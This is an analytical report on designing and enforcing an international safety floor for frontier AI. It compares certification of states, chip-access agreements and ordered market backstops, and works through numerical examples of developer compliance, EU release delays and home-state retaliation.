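Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, much as existing bodies audit governments' oversight of aviation and shipping. To be certified, a state would have to adopt common standards and show that it could enforce them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major states could start the organisation and use trade to draw in the rest.

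The standards might require three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for each model above the threshold and another for the company itself. A third kind would cover operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, who could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. These controls would apply before and during training. The ordered backstops could use them as the floor, so A would have to license training to gain qualified status.

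The plan has no order of claims. States are either certified or not, and members would ban imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified state. In the example, B would refuse both the developer's model and a car designed with it in another country. The ban would close the gap that the EU's AI Act leaves for work done with a model in a third country.

Such a ban would be hard to apply. Timber certification follows wood from the forest to the shop by checking each company that handles it. Trager and colleagues note that digital files can be marked, but they accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A finished car may carry no trace of the AI model that helped design it, so customs officers would have to rely on what the manufacturer told them.

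Members could also ban exports of advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states. The strongest version of the plan makes both bans a condition of membership. Otherwise, each member might leave another to bear the cost of punishing an offender. A member that failed to enforce the bans would lose its own certification and its access to the other members' markets. Enforcement would then be the default, and members could avoid it only by acting together.

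In the example, this condition would discourage D from letting the untested model in, because D would risk its trade with B and C. The UTPR has no such penalty, since a country that repeals it loses only its share of the revenue.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the condition could also speed up a collapse. If one key state left, others might follow, because staying would mean cutting off trade with it. The minimum tax gives another reason for doubt. Its members did act together, but they did so to exempt American groups, under what the Atlantic Council describes as pressure from the Trump administration. A requirement to act together protects a rule better against a single reluctant member than against a country that can threaten all the members at once.

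Import bans also have to satisfy trade law. It is uncertain how far World Trade Organization (WTO) rules cover AI. Assuming they do, Trager and colleagues think the bans could be lawful if they protect safety and do not discriminate arbitrarily. A WTO panel might ask how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available.

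The ordered backstops should do better on the last question. B would act only if A had not, would examine one model, and would admit it once the developer had run the missing tests. A ban on everything made with AI from A would also affect a developer there that had voluntarily met every duty, and it could point to B's inspection as the milder measure. Refusing a model because of how its developer guards the weights is harder to defend than refusing it because of what it can do, since lawyers still debate how far the safety exceptions cover the way a product is made.

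### Making access to chips conditional

Belfield would enforce the floor earlier, when states import advanced chips. An international agency would check states' frontier AI rules, and only states with certified rules could import the chips under a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first steps would be to give each chip a unique number, register it and audit a random sample to check that the chips are where they should be.

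Chip controls affect training and internal use even if the developer never sells the model abroad, an advantage that the market states lack. The chip supply chain is also unusually concentrated. Belfield finds that many of its steps depend on one to three companies, whereas goods subject to nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

But a chip that A already owns keeps working after A loses its certificate. The threat concerns future models and grows only as A's chips become outdated. It also depends on progress still requiring huge amounts of computing power. Belfield says the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, changed that.

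Few states can make the threat. B, C and D may be large markets but supply nothing that A needs to make chips. The United States is home to the leading chip designers and already restricts exports to China, so the agreement would build on an existing power. The threat could put pressure on China or on a Gulf state that wants American chips. It would do little about a shortfall in the United States, unless countries that make chips or chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, were willing to cut off their main ally.

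In September 2024, Belfield could assume that the United States was building its own rules for frontier AI, because a presidential order required developers to report large training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has since opposed American states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

| | Ordered backstops | Certification of states | Chip agreement |
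|---|---|---|---|
| What do other states judge? | A's rule for each duty and, failing that, the developer's model | A's whole system of regulation | A's whole system of regulation |
| What can they withhold? | Entry for a new model | Entry for anything made with A's AI, and exports of inputs | Advanced chips |
| When does it take effect? | At release | Whenever A trades | Before future training |
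| Who can use it? | Any market state, though small ones have little leverage | Members, with more effect if they are large markets | States that supply chips or the machines to make them |
| Does it affect internal use? | Indirectly | Yes, if A licenses training to keep its certificate | Yes, for models that need new chips |

The three designs could work together. Certification would provide a body to decide which home rules qualify, and the ordered backstops would let market states act on an individual model when its home rule did not qualify. Chip controls would help most when training moves to a state that must import its chips, because the supplier could then require the state with the first claim to exercise that claim.

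### Could a home state gain recognition it has not earned?

All three designs need somebody to decide whether a home state's rules are good enough, and governments might make that decision for political reasons. The minimum tax gives this objection considerable support. The FACT Coalition, an American alliance that campaigns against tax avoidance, describes the criteria for the side-by-side exemption as "designed to precisely mirror the U.S. status quo". China, Poland and the Czech Republic objected that they were not eligible, according to *G7 France*, a collection of briefings for the 2026 summit in Évian.

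Governments loosened that test even though its main standard was a number. Whether A's regulator is competent to test an AI model is a matter of judgement, so a favour would be easier to grant and harder for outsiders to detect. B could also refuse to recognise a sound Chinese rule to protect its own developers or please Washington.

The United States already has laws it could put forward for recognition. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are moving the country towards a common baseline and could lay the groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, and his company would benefit if other countries accepted those laws in place of their own. Of the duties in the example, the United States could reasonably claim that California's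 law qualifies for incident reporting. The law shouldn't qualify for testing, because it gives the state no general power to test a model.

Judging each duty separately would make such a favour more visible, since governments would have to say that a law without a testing power was as good as one with it. They could also publish their reasons and let the status expire after two years unless they renewed it. The American tax exemption continues unless the members agree to end it, whereas A would need their agreement to keep its status.

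Voting rules are more difficult. Trager and colleagues consider reserving seats on the governing board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. They reason that powerful states may otherwise stay away. But the United States and China would then help judge their own regulators. A could keep its seat and abstain when the board voted on A, though a powerful state can still pressure the members who do vote.

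None of this would stop a determined government with enough leverage, so it matters what B gives up when it recognises A. If recognition cancelled the developer's duties in B, an undeserved certificate would leave users in B worse off than they are under current EU law. If B kept the duties and accepted A's certificate only as evidence, the developer would still save the cost of a second assessment. B could then re-examine whether a model complies after an incident, or test one certified model in five at random, without A's consent and without first persuading the other states to withdraw A's status, though it would have to bear any retaliation.

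## Would market states enforce the floor, and would developers and home states yield?

The order of claims would determine when market states may act against a developer, but it would not give them a reason to act. Under the tax, that reason is revenue. An AI floor would depend on whether market states insist on the missing measures, whether the developer supplies them or leaves, and whether the home state retaliates. Market and home states both have to predict what the developer will do, so the analysis begins with its decision.

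### When compliance pays

A developer that cares only about profit will comply if complying costs less than the profit it would otherwise lose in the enforcing markets. For example, if the enforcing states want a risk report in their own format, writing it might cost €5 million and change nothing in other markets. They might also want the developer to retrain its model to remove a dangerous ability, at a cost of €20 million. The developer would then sell the retrained model everywhere, because maintaining two versions would cost even more.

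| Profit at stake in the enforcing markets | Duty for one region, costing €5 million | Duty on the model itself, costing €20 million |
|---|---|---|
| €30 million | Complies and keeps €25 million | Complies worldwide and keeps €10 million |
| €15 million | Complies and keeps €10 million | Withdraws, because complying would lose €5 million |

The profit at stake depends on which states enforce the duty. In the earlier example, the developer expected yearly sales of €500 million in B, €300 million in C and €200 million in D. If profit is proportional to sales, the €30 million profit is made up of €15 million from B, €9 million from C and €6 million from D. No state can force the retraining alone. B and C together put €24 million at stake, and B and D €21 million, so either pair is enough. C and D together put only €15 million at stake, which is not enough, so B has to take part along with at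 least one of the others.

A ban that covers only a new model also puts less pressure on the developer, because customers can keep paying for older models. If those models earn €12 million of the €30 million profit from the three markets, only €18 million is at stake, and the developer does better to withhold the new model.

Whether the EU could pass this test alone depends on its share of a developer's profit. If a model earns €100 million in profit worldwide and a duty costs €20 million, the enforcing markets must account for more than a fifth of that profit. Apple made nearly 27% of its sales in Europe in its latest fiscal year, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe*, but Apple does not report the EU's share separately. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue that comes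 from the EU, or even from outside the United States.

Developers may also look beyond a single model. If a developer gives in on retraining, it can expect further demands, so it might instead leave a market that would still be profitable. But if a rival complies and stays, the developer that left may lose customers for good.

### What a developer can split by market

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for what happens when a company follows one market's strict rule everywhere, even though no other government requires it. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) summarises the conditions for it. A large market with a capable regulator must adopt strict rules for something "inelastic", meaning that companies cannot easily move it out of the regulator's reach. The product must also be indivisible, so that one version for all markets is cheaper than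 several.

The EU required USB-C charging sockets only for phones sold in the EU. Apple could have kept its Lightning socket on iPhones sold elsewhere, but from the iPhone 15 onwards it fitted USB-C worldwide. No other government cared enough about the Lightning socket to object.

An AI model is only partly indivisible. If the developer removes a dangerous ability in training, the ability is missing from every copy, and better protection of the weights benefits people everywhere. But a developer can easily vary content filters, features and paperwork by the user's location.

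The developer can also vary the release date, which matters for testing, the duty best suited to a backstop. Suppose the €20 million is now the cost of a testing duty, with €12 million for the tests and €8 million in sales lost by delaying the launch everywhere until the tests finish. The developer can avoid losing the €8 million by launching immediately in A and later in the enforcing markets. It then pays only for the tests, so it does better to run them than to withdraw, even if the enforcing markets are worth only €15 million. Europeans receive a tested model, but users elsewhere spend several months with an untested one. During those months, people in Europe are also exposed to any harm that crosses borders, such as a cyberattack.

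A developer might instead move the regulated activity. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair use defence. People in Europe could read extracts, even though the scanning might have infringed copyright if Google had done it in the EU. AI developers may be able to do the same with training data, because it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU.

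In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University warns that developers may move their work to places with fewer safety checks. He proposes auditable "governance passports" as a condition of market access. The EU's AI Act already limits the benefit of moving, because its safety duties apply to models sold in the EU, wherever they were developed.

### Products that Europe did not get

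Developers have held AI products back from Europe several times. Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI's video tool Sora was still unavailable in the EU and the United Kingdom, and listed earlier delays to products from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. In October 2026, Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) named three more products that had reached Americans but largely not people in the EU: Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots.

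Lists like these leave out the products that arrived on time. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counted both, across 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to their US release, the companies delayed or withheld 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU.

The most capable models nearly always arrived on time. The one exception in the EU was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Its web app came 71 days late, while Opus was the highest-ranked model, but European developers could build on it through the API from the first day.

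GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data. The UK has broadly similar data protection law but had fewer delays, probably because the EU enforced its version more aggressively and was slower to explain how it applied to language models. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release.

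These figures suggest that leading developers seldom give up the European market over rules of the kind that applied until mid-2026. They are weaker evidence of how developers would respond to an expensive duty on the model itself, because the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The dispute over Siri involved a different kind of law, the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to let rival assistants work with its devices. In June 2026 Apple said it could not do this without exposing users' private data and that the Commission had rejected its proposals, according to The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU*. The Commission replied that the decision to delay was "Apple's and Apple's only". Its spokesman said Apple had asked for an exemption of at least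 18 months instead of finding a way to comply.

Apple launched the assistant in September in the UK but not in the EU or China, ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reported. Apple had also said that EU users would get it on Macs, though not on iPhones or iPads. A company that can switch a feature off by country and by device has little reason to apply one market's rule everywhere. Apple also risked little of its European revenue, because it kept selling iPhones there.

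Many European policymakers suspect that American companies delay launches to make a political point, according to CEPA, an American think tank. The companies say they are being prudent. A delay can have both motives, and a regulator usually cannot see enough of a company's costs to tell a bluff from a real intention to leave, which makes it harder for a market state to decide whether to enforce the floor.

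### Whether a market state would go first

Suppose B demands the retraining. If the developer agrees, the safer model reduces expected harm by €40 million worldwide, including €8 million in B. If the developer withdraws, people and companies in B lose the use of the model, worth €10 million to them, but avoid €3 million of harm. The other harms remain, because people elsewhere still use the dangerous model. Enforcement costs B €1 million in either case.

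If *p* is the probability that the developer yields, B's expected gain in millions of euros is:

8*p* − 7(1 − *p*) − 1 = 15*p* − 8

B should therefore enforce the duty if it thinks the developer is more than about 53% likely to yield. A state that collects a top-up tax has an easier decision, because it receives money even if the group refuses to change anything. B receives nothing if the developer leaves, and if the developer stays, most of the benefit goes to other countries.

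B would prefer that other states take the risk, because if they could force the retraining without it, B would gain the same €8 million and spend nothing. In the example, B's share of the market is too large for the others to succeed without it. But B needs only one of C and D, so each can hope that the other will join. Countries that have to maintain an unused tax backstop face the same temptation. It is stronger here because a country that helps to bar a model risks losing its own access to it.

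The EU is the most likely to enforce the floor first. It is a large market, and it already has a law that the Commission is obliged to enforce. A Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that the EU wanted the newest models but would not compromise on its safety standards, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. He added that the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to most of the leading models and was testing them, so some developers already cooperate.

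The Commission has so far acted without sacrificing much. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Requests for information do not establish a breach, and ordering the withdrawal of a leading model would test the Commission's resolve much more.

European companies could oppose such an order as strongly as American ones. In July 2025 the heads of 44 of them, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025). They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would discourage investment. CEPA reported that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was the first EU leader to call for a pause.

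A study publicised in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes the EU's later changes to its rules as a "partial retreat" and argues that the rules are hard to adjust but not hard to remove. If so, governments that only wanted to reverse one unpopular ban might weaken the whole law instead.

The €10 million figure for the loss assumes that people in B have no good substitute, but open-weight models now offer one for many purposes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under a permissive licence in January 2025, along with six smaller versions. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, published the weights of its much larger Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it. Some of these models run on modest hardware, while others need a server.

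Suppose a substitute reduces B's loss of use from €10 million to €4 million but is just as dangerous as the barred model. B then avoids no harm by keeping the original out, but the required probability still falls from 53% to about 42% (5 divided by 12), so B can enforce more readily.

A European Commission report quoted by the law firm King & Spalding describes reliance on non-EU AI as a threat to democratic governance and recommends reducing it. In the longer term, better European models would make it easier for the EU to bar an American one, but they would also give foreign governments a reason to suspect that a safety ban was really meant to protect European companies.

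### How Washington and Beijing might respond

A home state can raise the cost of enforcement. If A threatened tariffs that would cost B €10 million, B would lose €3 million by enforcing the duty even if it were certain that the developer would yield (8 − 1 − 10). Suppose retaliation would also cost A €3 million and, if it worked, would save A's developer the €20 million cost of retraining. If A's government counted only those two amounts, it would retaliate if it expected a chance of success above 15%. If it also counted €10 million of harm that the retraining would prevent in A, it would need a chance above 30%.

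The United States has used threats of this kind against foreign digital rules, as it used section 899 against the tax backstop. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum on using tariffs against foreign digital taxes, fines and policies that burden American companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. In August he threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to countries with digital taxes or regulations. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in retaliation for the EU's treatment of American companies.

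Canada's retreat shows that such threats can work against a close ally, at least over a tax. The EU has held out longer on regulation. The Straits Times reported in June 2026 that the Commission would not repeal or change the Digital Markets Act in response to Apple's complaints. None of these disputes centred on frontier safety duties. Washington might see an order to test for biological weapons risks differently from a tax on advertising revenue, but it has opposed such safety duties at home too.

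The American government also has direct power over the developers. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, but the company refused to allow them in autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term previously reserved for companies linked to hostile states, according to CFG (2026), a European think tank. A federal judge blocked the measure. If a foreign safety floor required a limit that Washington disliked, a developer could have to choose between punishment at home and exclusion from the foreign market.

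Washington can take models away from market states as well. GovAI reports that American export controls led Anthropic to pull its models Fable, which was widely available, and Mythos, which it had offered only to selected users. It suggests that American security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than European regulation does. For B, this weakens the case for leniency, because a state that gives up its safety demands to keep a model may lose the model anyway.

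China enforces its own conditions for market access and accepts the loss of foreign products. Lancieri and colleagues recall that Google and Meta left rather than meet some of its requirements. The new Siri is unavailable there while Apple works through the local rules. Beijing would have little reason to help enforce a safety floor that Western governments had written alone.

China might be more willing to help with a floor that it had helped to write. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The November 2026 assessment led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommends tests for dangerous abilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and shared ways to verify safety commitments. People from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax contributed. The document states that it does not represent the position of any country or company, so it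 is evidence only that experts in China can support such measures.

Some developers now say they want limits. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules that month. A developer has a commercial reason to prefer binding rules to voluntary ones, because binding rules also slow its rivals. This preference helps market states only if the developer wants foreign governments to enforce the rules. OpenAI would like American laws to become the basis of a global framework, and it may be hoping to avoid stricter laws abroad.

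The United States and China agreed in September to begin a dialogue on AI. Most frontier developers are based in these two countries, so an agreement between them on even a few safety duties would do more than a European ban, because it could also cover developers' internal use of their models. So far they have agreed only to talk, and neither has accepted another country's right to judge its developers.

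### Fragmentation, with bursts of cooperation

Lancieri and colleagues model these decisions in three steps. First, a government regulates conduct within its borders. Companies then comply, withdraw, or evade the rule by moving the activity abroad while still serving customers in the country. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad, as the EU did with the AI Act. Other governments make the same choices at the same time, and companies can reward a lenient government with jobs and investment.

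The model has four possible outcomes, depending on how far governments disagree and how much companies lose by making different versions for different markets.

| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Separate versions cost little, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Separate versions are costly, and governments can bridge their differences | Competition law, through shared international bodies |
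| Brussels effect | Separate versions are costly, and other governments don't much mind the strict rule | USB-C sockets |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules despite the cost | Control of online content |

Lancieri and colleagues predict that AI regulation will be fragmented, with occasional cooperation. Governments see AI leadership as a matter of national security, so they will not let a foreign regulator set the terms, even if separate regimes leave them with worse models. But very large models need scale, and the losses from fragmentation may push friendly countries into clubs. The United States and Europe might align some of their rules, which would also isolate China further.

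A CSIS comparison of American state bills, the EU AI Act and companies' voluntary frameworks supports a strong reply. CSIS sees an imperfect consensus forming as governments and companies learn from one another. Lancieri and colleagues mostly treat AI regulation as a whole, including copyright, privacy and industrial policy. Governments that disagree about those subjects may still want frontier developers to publish a safety plan, test for a short list of dangers and report serious incidents promptly. California, New York and the EU already require versions of some of these measures. A developer can reuse most of the work from one jurisdiction in another, so it has little reason to fight each law or leave.

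The reply is persuasive for duties that cost €5 million in the example. Governments have converged mainly on documents and reports, which companies can supply without changing a model or delaying its launch. CSIS itself notes that governments still disagree about definitions and scope, and that such details have often blocked legislation. Fragmentation still looks more likely for a €20 million duty, because at that cost a developer would consider leaving and its home state would consider retaliating.

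Lancieri and colleagues write that they could be proved wrong if more countries come to agree that AI threatens humanity and needs safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. They saw no such consensus when they wrote, before the attack on Hugging Face, the public calls to slow down and the new dialogue between Washington and Beijing. If these events change how the two governments see the danger, the home states would have their own reason to adopt a floor, and market states would have less need to threaten anyone. A club of Western countries would achieve less. It could bind American developers if Washington joined, but anyone could still get an open-weight model from a Chinese developer outside the club.
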